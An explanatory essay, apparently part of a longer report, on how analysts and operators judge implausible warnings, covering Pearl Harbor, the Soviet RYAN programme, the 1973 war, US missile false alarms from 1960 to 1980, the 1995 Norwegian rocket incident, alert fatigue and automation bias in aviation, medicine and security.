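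The economist Thomas Schelling wrote the foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor. In the passages quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he warns against treating the unfamiliar as improbable and notes that an excellent deterrent can also be an excellent target. An American could see the fleet at Pearl Harbor as a reason for Japan to keep the peace, while a Japanese planner could see it as the first thing to destroy. Schelling called the underlying problem "a poverty of expectations", a phrase quoted on the publisher's page for Wohlstetter's book.

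### Why Soviet leaders expected an attack

Two observers can disagree completely about whether the same act makes sense. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) describes how Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. They called the programme RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive (2018) has published speeches in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, explained the reasons for it to his officers. Its documents also show that fear of war had reached the Politburo and the General Staff by the autumn of 1983, when Petrov's alarm sounded.

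The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* describes a Soviet computer program from 1979 that assessed the risk of an American first strike from military, political and economic indicators. A program like this cannot provide an independent check on its designers' fears, because they choose the indicators and decide what each one means.

American leaders had trouble believing that the Soviet fear was real. The National Security Archive reports that in March 1984 President Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders feared the United States or were just producing propaganda. The Archive's answer is that they were doing both, and it quotes a CIA article which concluded that the fears, "while exaggerated, were scarcely insane". According to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Soviet estimates of the danger were highest between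 1982 and 1984, and historians still disagree about whether American and NATO activities justified them.

Some of the fear came from an earlier failure to act on a true warning. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) writes that Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but believed he could prevent it by avoiding provocation. The CIA study of the war scare finds that memories of that invasion influenced RYAN forty years later. The lesson Soviet leaders took from Stalin's mistake made them more likely to believe a false warning.

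A Politburo member who believed the warnings from RYAN would have had less reason than Petrov to dismiss the alarm. In the invented example from earlier, the chance that a report of five missiles was true ranged from about 1 in 50,000 on a quiet watch to 28% in a crisis when a limited strike seemed more likely. The Politburo member's estimate could have been much nearer 28%.

### Attacks that look unlikely on purpose

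The enemy can also change these probabilities. If defenders are known to dismiss any report of fewer than ten missiles, an attacker has a reason to send nine. In the crisis example, 1% of real attacks consisted of five missiles, so a report of five had a 2% chance of being true. Suppose attackers learned that defenders ignored these reports and began sending five missiles in half of their attacks. A report of five would then be as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, and the chance that it was true would rise to 50%.

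Disbelief can also make a foolish attack more sensible. An analyst may think an enemy would never attack because the defenders would easily defeat it. If the defenders agree and don't prepare, the attack is more likely to succeed.

A small attack can do only limited damage, however, so Soviet planners could accept missing one without knowing what the Americans would do. Ignoring small attacks is much more dangerous if a small attack could prevent retaliation.

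In *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, Wright and Fetter (2026) consider weapons that enter orbit and come down on a target before completing a full circle of the Earth. An attacker might disguise one as an ordinary satellite launch. The United States, China and Russia launched 303 space rockets between them in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and American warning crews quickly and correctly classify such launches as harmless. Wright and Fetter think there is a good chance that the crews would also classify a well-disguised weapon as harmless.

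A government probably would not try a disguised attack in normal circumstances. It could not be confident of preventing retaliation, and several launches close together would arouse suspicion, which limits the size of the attack. It might take the risk only if it believed that a nuclear strike against it was likely anyway. Soviet leaders set up RYAN because they feared such a strike. An analyst would therefore have to know how frightened the other side was before ruling out a disguised attack as irrational.

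Treating every launch as a possible attack would also be dangerous. Wright and Fetter warn that the existence of such weapons could lead countries to allow themselves less time for decisions in a crisis, which would be destabilising. They suggest strict advance notice of satellite launches during crises, a ban on the flight tests that would demonstrate the weapon, and procedures to ensure that someone with the authority to retaliate would survive. Advance notice would make an unannounced launch more suspicious, but launches are often postponed, so a change of schedule would still be weak evidence of an attack. Ensuring that someone could retaliate would help even if analysts misjudged the enemy's intentions, because the enemy would have less to gain from attacking.

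### Comparing several explanations

Smith recommends that analysts use a structured method such as analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed. Analysts using this method list the possible explanations, then consider how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it is of little use however much of it there is.

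The table applies this method to the situation in early October 1973. The entries are illustrative.

| Evidence | If Egypt is holding an exercise | If Egypt is about to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian forces gather near the Suez Canal | Expected | Expected |
| The deployment is larger than any before it | Surprising | Expected |
| Syria deploys its forces at the same time | Needs a separate explanation | Expected |
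| Egypt cannot paralyse Israel's air force | Expected | Surprising, if Egypt would not fight without this ability |

The first row does not help distinguish an exercise from an attack. The second and third rows point towards war, but an analyst who explained each away separately might not notice how much they had in common. The last row contains "the conception", and an analyst who was certain of that theory would let this row outweigh the others and still conclude that Egypt was holding an exercise.

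The method can therefore expose a premise, but it can't show whether the premise is true. The analysts of 1962 had considered the correct possibility, that the Soviets might put missiles in Cuba. Smith accepts that checking their assumption about Moscow's view of the United States might not have changed their minds about Khrushchev. He thinks it could at least have led them to state the assumption openly, which would have let readers such as McCone dispute it.

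A table of this kind should also record the absence of expected evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which applies a Bayesian model to Pearl Harbor, treats the Japanese fleet's radio silence as a signal. A fleet preparing a surprise attack has more reason to stay silent than one on routine duties.

Another remedy is to have a group play the enemy. Kent describes an intelligence service that set up an imitation Kremlin staff, including some former communists. The group soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but Kent thought no actual Soviet leader would have considered them. Such a group may find ideas that other analysts missed, but its members still have to guess what a particular leader believes.

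### The failures that people remember

Cuba, Yom Kippur and Pearl Harbor are famous because the reasoning failed. Grabo, in *Warning Intelligence*, notes that everyone hears about disasters such as Pearl Harbor, while successful warnings may go unnoticed even within the government. Correct dismissals also get little notice, since few people write books about attacks that analysts rightly said would not happen. Kent claims that formal estimates had correctly predicted other governments' actions in hundreds of cases, though he was defending his own office.

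Suppose analysts receive 1,000 reports of attacks that would make no strategic sense, and ten are true. If they dismiss all 1,000, they will be right 99% of the time but miss ten attacks. Historians who study only those ten will learn that the reasoning can fail, but not how often it does. Being right 99% of the time doesn't show that dismissing the reports was wise, because one missed attack may do more harm than hundreds of unnecessary alerts.

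A correct forecast can also strengthen a bad theory. According to INSS, Zeira told the Israeli government in April 1973 that Egypt was very unlikely to open fire in May, because it knew that its forces were inferior. The forecast was correct, but Egypt attacked in October, when its forces were still inferior.

### A build-up of signs and a single alarm

Petrov had to decide whether there were any missiles. In 1973, the Egyptian and Syrian forces were certainly there, and the Israelis had to decide what they were for. A strong argument that Egypt would not attack could make an exercise a more likely explanation, but it was no reason to doubt that the forces were there. Tyler's radar contact was similar, because the aircraft were real and he was mistaken about whose they were.

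A build-up also produces many separate signs over days or weeks. Suppose the chance of war is 1% and each sign is twice as likely before an attack as during an exercise. One sign raises the probability to only about 2%, which is easy to dismiss. Seven independent signs raise it to 56%. An analyst who forgets the earlier signs and compares each new one with the original 1% will never become alarmed. The 56% is too high if one large exercise would produce most of the signs together, so an analyst needs to find signs that an exercise would not produce.

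There is usually time to look for more evidence. Petrov had a few minutes and could do little to get any, but the Israelis had days in which they could have collected more intelligence and strengthened their defences without deciding that war was certain. The Agranat Commission concluded that the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up of the reserves at the beginning of the week before the war, to match the opposing forces, and an extensive one by the morning of Friday 5 October, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear.

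## What made missile-warning crews disbelieve their computers, 1960 to 1995

Missile-warning crews have only minutes to interpret an alarm, far less than the days the Israelis had to interpret the signs of 1973. Declassified documents show how American crews used those minutes in 1960, 1979 and 1980, and a Russian alarm in 1995 is a useful comparison. The American crews rejected the alarms mainly because they could not see other evidence that a real attack would have produced, and the enemy's motives played little part in their decisions.

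| Alarm | What the system reported | What was implausible | What other sources showed | What settled it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1960 | A missile threat at the highest alarm level | The computer predicted no impacts | Little, as the site had no tracking radar yet | The missing impact predictions |
| United States, November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 missiles from submarines | Nothing in the attack itself | Satellites and radars were working and detected nothing | The sensor data |
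| United States, June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | The numbers jumped about and differed between command posts | Satellites and radars detected nothing | The sensor data and the conflicting displays |
| Russia, January 1995 | One missile rising off northern Norway | One missile is an odd way to start a war, unless it is meant to blind radars | No other missiles followed | Probably the rocket's path, which led away from Russia |

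### The moon over Greenland, October 1960

The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System was a chain of giant radars built to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Its first site, at Thule in Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960. Each antenna sent out two fans of radar pulses, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A computer used the echoes to estimate a missile's path and predict roughly where it would land.

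Four days later the rising moon set off a level-five alarm, then the highest level, at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, the staff treated it as a false alarm because no impact predictions followed. A computer tracking real missiles should have predicted where they would land.

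A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses, so a computer can match the echo to a later pulse and calculate a much shorter distance. The moon also moved far too slowly for a missile. It reached the upper fan 20 minutes after the lower one, while planners expected a missile's entire flight to last 33 to 46 minutes. But the crew could not have used this clue until those 20 minutes had passed.

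Popular versions of the story include three details missing from Ray's history. One is that the radar reported an attack with 99.9% certainty, a claim that *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) repeats 55 years after the event. Another is that NORAD's deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. The third is that the radar seemed to show more missiles than the Soviet Union had.

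Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting at the time of the alarm, and a government is unlikely to attack a country while its own leader is visiting. A very large missile count would also have been a good reason for doubt. Ray mentions an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union could launch 100 long-range missiles by 1960, but he doesn't say how many missiles the alarm indicated.

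The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) cites *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), a declassified history by the Institute for Defense Analyses that covers this alarm. The Archive's summary says only that people quickly understood the report to be false. Wright notes that some accounts describe a calm check of the system and others a "sense of panic". Slemon may well have asked his question, but of the two reasons for disbelieving the alarm, an official history supports only the missing impact predictions.

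Engineers then stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. The original specification was for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, and apparently nobody had thought of the moon. The next causes of false alarms were also unanticipated. Test equipment and vehicles near the antennas produced spurious reports in a single fan, so engineers fitted suppressors to the vehicles and moved the test equipment into screened rooms. Satellites and their debris then set off alarms in both fans until engineers modified the system again in July 1961. Thule's tracking radar, which was meant to reduce false alarms, was finished the same month.

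### A simulated war, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. A later briefing by the National Security Archive puts the number of missiles at 1,400. The U.S. Space Force says NORAD had scheduled a test of new warning software that day, with a simulated world war running on an off-line backup system. Somehow the simulated launches reached the live displays.

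Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and many accounts still say so. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the test software's output was "inexplicably transferred" to the regular display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Strategic plausibility did little to help crews judge whether this report was real. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the pattern as an unmistakable attempt to destroy command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, which was the attack American officers had trained for. People write test scenarios to resemble real attacks, so the report's content was about as likely in a test as in a war (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Wright says fairly calm relations with Moscow made people sceptical from the start, but that was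 a reason to doubt any report of an attack.

Data sent directly from the sensors revealed the error, according to a report to President Carter by Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, attached to Odom's memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they correctly began the procedures for a mass raid. But some sensors also sent their data straight to other command posts. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that the data did not match NORAD's display. The warning satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars were also working and had detected none of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles on the screen.

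Brown says it took less than six minutes to establish that the alarm was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment that there was no attack. The two figures may cover different steps.

Accounts also differ on how far the military reacted. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Wright adds that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert, but Brown reported that nobody activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for nuclear forces. Brown had reason to sound reassuring, but he was writing secretly to a president who could check his claims, so his version is probably more reliable.

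Afterwards Brown banned connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for "lack of funds".

### The faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in the communications equipment began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random.

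At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. The Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter, says the count quickly jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. As a precaution, SAC still ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Six minutes after the first alarm, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

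*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, found that every command post had recognised the error within minutes. Air Force staff gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real launch, and different command posts were seeing different things. The last two reasons required no theory about Soviet strategy. Pentagon staff also needed no such theory to notice that the 220 nuclear missiles reported to have landed had had no effect.

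NORAD's display received its data by a different route and never showed an attack. This helped expose the error, but it also kept NORAD's staff from seeing what the other posts saw. The confusion lasted about half an hour. At one point the duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, a formal telephone meeting, to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The standard procedures for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off, and the aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack.

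NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the false missile warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers had installed software to catch the error, but it failed. By then, people knew what the fault looked like. Budura (1980), in *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, lists the features of these alarms and a brief one on 28 May: different numbers at different command posts, and sudden large counts such as 200, 2,000 and 2,020. A count made up of 2s and 0s was now much more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack.

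As well as fixing the chip, NORAD removed the space for missile numbers from its test messages. It also added error-detecting codes and a display of what it was sending to the other posts. A fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, describes Voice Tell, a telephone link that let one command centre immediately tell the others to disregard a false display. The link was to operate until a review of the whole system was complete. SAC's duty officer had previously had to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors.

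NORAD never made the suspected chip fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence when Brown reported it in July.

### Brzezinski's night-time call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA. As the National Security Archive quotes it, Zbigniew Brzezinski told Gates that his military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches.

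The date of the call is unclear. Gates blames exercise tapes, which points to November 1979, and the Archive dates the call to 9 November. Brzezinski himself gave the date as 19 November in a 2013 interview, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*. Two nearly identical articles from late 2019 also disagree. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) links the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

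The June alarm fits better than the November one. Later histories usually place the November alarm at about 10:50 a.m. Washington time, whereas the June alarm began before 2:30 a.m. Odom followed the June conference call, which he described as "eerie". The figure of 2,200 also looks like the output of a chip that turned 0s into 2s, though 250 does not.

The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes an earlier call that woke Odom on 3 October 1979, about a single missile off Oregon. Brzezinski may have combined several alarms in his memory. Some call probably took place, but his story is weak evidence that an American president came within a minute of having to decide whether to retaliate. Hart and Goldwater report that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the type that brings in the president.

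### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed steeply north through a corridor that American missiles from North Dakota might use to reach Moscow. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews.

The rocket worried the Russians because, as Forden explained, it resembled a missile sent ahead to blind their radars. Such an attack would explain a single missile, but many more would soon have followed, and none did. By the usual account, the radars also showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Russian nuclear forces stood down after about eight minutes on high alert.

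The public record of what Russian commanders thought is much thinner than the American one, so it is hard to say which consideration was decisive. The case does show a limit to checking one sensor against another, because the radar had correctly detected a large rocket and a second sensor that observed it would only have confirmed this.

### Why engineers want two kinds of sensor

Hart and Goldwater call the American design "dual phenomenology". Like the Soviet design, it paired heat-sensing satellites with ground radars, because a real attack should show up on both and whatever caused a false alarm on one should not cause one on the other. The rising moon, for example, may set off a false alarm on a radar, but it does not resemble a rocket engine in satellite data.

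When two kinds of sensor detect nothing, that can outweigh a very convincing display. In the invented crisis from earlier, a report of a mass attack had a 93% chance of being true, or odds of about 14 to 1. Suppose working satellites would miss such an attack only 1% of the time. If they detect nothing, the odds fall to about 0.14 to 1, or a 12% chance. If independent, equally reliable radars also detect nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 0.1%.

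Silence from the sensors is evidence against an attack only if they are working and have had time to detect one. A broken or jammed sensor is silent whether or not there is an attack, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1. Brown was careful to tell Carter that the satellites and radars were operating normally during the November 1979 false alarm.

The order in which sensors respond can be evidence too. On 21 June 1978, a computer error in the PARCS radar system led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, explains that an attack seemed very unlikely from the start because PARCS was one of the last systems in the warning sequence. It detects missiles near the end of their flight, after other sensors should have reported them.

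Sensors based on different physics are of little use if their data all pass through the same faulty computer. Neither the 1979 nor the 1980 alarm began in a sensor. The satellites, and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD. The other sensors, including the Arctic radars, reported only to NORAD, which passed on the results. When SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by the Arctic radars, SAC could not check those radars directly and had to rely on the satellites and a telephone call to NORAD.

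Confirming a warning also takes time. A land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, but one from a submarine could arrive much sooner and destroy some of the sensors and command posts, so SAC's crews started their engines before anyone had confirmed the warning. Brown told Carter that the bombers' alert status had to rise at any warning, however unlikely it might look in retrospect. The new instruction to compare the data first made unnecessary alerts less likely but left bombers less time to escape.

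### Brown's confidence and Sagan's reply

In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) suggested to Carter how to answer questions about the June alarms. He wrote that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, however it arose, and that there was "no chance" of anyone taking an irretrievable action because of ambiguous computer information. He had sounded more worried a week earlier, when he told Carter that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computer system and that he considered the situation "very serious", though he was still confident that the safeguards would prevent irreversible action.

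Hart and Goldwater largely agreed with him, concluding that the United States had not been close to nuclear war because people had correctly recognized the machines' information as false. The record supports this. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, counted seven false alarms since 1960, and NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. Crews also had plenty of practice evaluating warnings. In the 18 months to June 1980, they held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and none was an attack.

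Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied these incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), thought officials were too reassured by good outcomes. In the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the same alarms could have ended differently during a serious political crisis or Soviet missile tests, when officers might have been more nervous and launched the bombers "or worse". He also thought that by blaming a cheap chip or the wrong tape, officials avoided asking what was wrong with the design of the whole command system.

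Missile tests were common. Brown mentions about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year that duty officers quickly dismissed. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes one that was harder to dismiss, less than three months before the chip failed. Soviet forces launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the area one of them might have hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. If SAC's display had shown 200 missiles during that exercise, the sensors would have confirmed that missiles were in flight.

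Such a coincidence would have been unlikely, though. If 55 test launches came at random times during a year, the chance of one falling within a given half-hour alarm would be about 1 in 320. Sagan's point about crises is stronger, because a crisis can last for weeks, changes how people judge every alarm in that time, and makes other military activity more likely. False warnings did occur during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some of them involving NORAD, though few people knew about them for many years. They did not lead to war, which is some evidence for Brown's view, but they show that an alarm during a crisis was a realistic possibility.

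Brown's "no chance" goes well beyond the evidence. Brzezinski's seven alarms and the five serious ones between June 1978 and June 1980 make twelve, all of which ended safely. Even if each had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of getting through all twelve would have been 28%. The real risk was surely far below 10%, since a launch would have required several more decisions by senior people. But that conclusion depends on how well they would have followed the procedures under pressure, which the alarms of 1979 and 1980 never tested.

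Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980), Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because he thought the military could not be left to review the problems alone.

Sagan worried that crews would believe a false alarm, but Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. On 3 June the command posts spent about half an hour sorting out numbers they already knew were wrong. Brown saw the same danger and told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one "to be ignored".

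## How operators come to doubt or trust an alarm

Brown feared that after enough false alarms, crews would ignore a real one. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, produced it in the laboratory by telling volunteers they were about to get an electric shock and then cancelling it. When he threatened them again, their bodies reacted less strongly. Later researchers asked whether false alarms have the same effect at work, and whether people can still pick out the true ones.

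### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system's silence is also an output, since it implies that nothing is wrong. In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, Meyer (2004) therefore separates two kinds of trust: compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. Petrov did not comply with Oko's alarm. A driver relies on a blind-spot light when they stop looking over their shoulder because it is off.

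How much an operator should trust or doubt an alarm depends on how the engineers have set the system. In the invented figures below, a machine runs for 1,000 hours and develops a fault in 20 of them.

| Setting of the alarm | Faults detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is true | Chance of a fault when the alarm is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 19 of 20 | 98 | 16% | 0.1% |
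| Strict | 12 of 20 | 5 | 71% | 0.8% |

An operator with the sensitive alarm can relax while it is quiet, but has good reason to check before acting when it sounds. An operator with the strict alarm should usually act as soon as it sounds, and should also watch the machine when the alarm is silent.

People don't fully separate the two kinds of trust. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid watched for system failures. An aid that missed failures seemed to reduce only the students' reliance. An aid that gave false alarms reduced both their compliance and their reliance, and harmed their overall performance more. Some of that loss of trust was unjustified, because an aid that raises too many alarms may still be very reliable when it is silent.

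### Responding to a share of the alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, responding to roughly half of the alarms when half were true. The others responded to nearly all of them or nearly none.

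If operators can't tell true alarms from false ones, matching their response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time. Someone who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

The cost of each mistake matters too. If ignoring a true alarm costs M and responding to a false one costs C, it is worth responding whenever:

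P(alarm is true) > C / (C + M)

If ignoring a true alarm does nine times as much harm as responding to a false one, an operator should respond whenever an alarm has more than a 10% chance of being true. If 25% of alarms are true, the operator should therefore respond to every alarm. An operator who instead matches their response rate to the share of alarms that are true would ignore three-quarters of all alarms.

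Matching would work very well, however, if the operator could pick out the true alarms. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, an operator who responds to 25 at random will find about six of the true ones, while one who can perfectly tell true alarms from false ones will find all 25. Both respond at the same rate, so we cannot tell from the rate alone whether an operator has learned to judge alarms or only to ignore most of them.

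Psychologists separate the two with a measure called d′, pronounced "d-prime". It compares how often someone responds to true alarms with how often they respond to false ones, after the function z has converted each rate to a position on a bell curve:

d′ = z(response rate to true alarms) − z(response rate to false alarms)

Suppose an operator responds to 90% of true alarms and 40% of false ones, which gives a d′ of 1.53. After a month of false alarms, the rates fall to 60% and 10%. The operator wastes much less time, but d′ is still 1.53, so the operator is no better at telling true alarms from false ones. An operator who had learned to judge the alarms' content might respond to 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, for a d′ of 2.56.

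### Controllers, doctors and security analysts

Air traffic controllers come close to ignoring only false alerts, at least with one kind of alert. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 warnings, recorded in real operations, that two aircraft were getting too close. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between control centres. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, which is consistent with the cry-wolf effect. But the study found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or took longer to respond. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, which means they were watching the traffic and did not need the alert to notice the danger.

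Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings that appeared when they prescribed a drug. An override is often correct, for example when the doctor already knows about the risk and is monitoring the patient.

Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined whether doctors were right to override alerts. Doctors overrode about 53% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate, though this share varied widely by type of alert. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of recommendations about kidney function, but reviewers agreed with 92% of the allergy overrides and only 12% of the kidney overrides.

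If the reviewers were right, doctors wrongly dismissed about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts, compared with about six of every 100 allergy alerts. Doctors overrode both types at nearly the same rate, which suggests that many had formed a habit of overriding alerts regardless of type. Comparing types of alert cannot show how well a doctor distinguishes one kidney alert from another, but these figures seem inconsistent with doctors reading each alert carefully.

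Operators often come to doubt alarms through alert fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as their number grows. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians. The clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and also less likely to accept one when more of the reminders were repeats. Ignoring a repeat is fairly reasonable, since it contains little new information, but a tired clinician may stop checking which reminders are repeats.

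Controllers may differ from doctors because their radar screen gives them their own view of the situation, and because they see within minutes whether two aircraft were on course to meet. A doctor who overrides a kidney warning may never hear what happened to the patient.

Computer security analysts face even more false alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) takes its title from a problem that analysts described in a survey of 20 people and interviews with 21. The analysts said that many alarms had what they called benign triggers, meaning that the software had correctly detected something unusual that had a legitimate explanation. For example, an administrator scanning the network for weaknesses can look like an intruder doing the same thing.

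Recognising a benign trigger takes knowledge of the organisation that the software does not have, so these analysts check alarms for plausibility all day. But a harmless explanation can be wrong, as Lieutenant Tyler's was for the radar contact at Pearl Harbor, and interviews can't show how often analysts explain away a real intrusion. The analysts wanted alarms to include their trigger and some context, which would help them check an innocent explanation as well as think of one.

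### When people believe the machine too readily

The opposite error is automation bias, which is accepting an automated system's output instead of looking at the other evidence. People can miss a problem because the system gives no alarm, or do something wrong because the system recommends it.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students with and without an automated aid in a simulated flight task. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, while students without it did so 97% of the time. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be completely reliable contradicted it.

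In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) showed professional pilots a false engine-fire message in a simulator while the other engine indicators were normal. Every pilot who saw the message shut down the engine. Most later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. The false alarm apparently altered their memory of the evidence they could have used to check it.

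*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, saw advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. How often participants changed their answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and how reliable the adviser was said to be.

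Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to different levels of knowledge, so some other difference between these groups could explain the pattern. The participants were members of the public and had nothing at stake. Still, the result is a reason to worry about operators who have had one short course on an AI system.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The more experienced radiologists did better than the less experienced ones only when the suggestions were wrong.

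| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would conclude that all three experience groups were equally good. When the suggestion was incorrect, even the very experienced group gave the wrong answer more often than the right one.

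Trials with newer systems have found the same weakness. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six cases with advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73%, against 85% for those with sound advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the three altered cases account for the whole gap, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. A better model would make such errors less often, but the trial measured what doctors do when one occurs.

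In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. AI advice improved the estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led experts to abandon a good estimate for a worse one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

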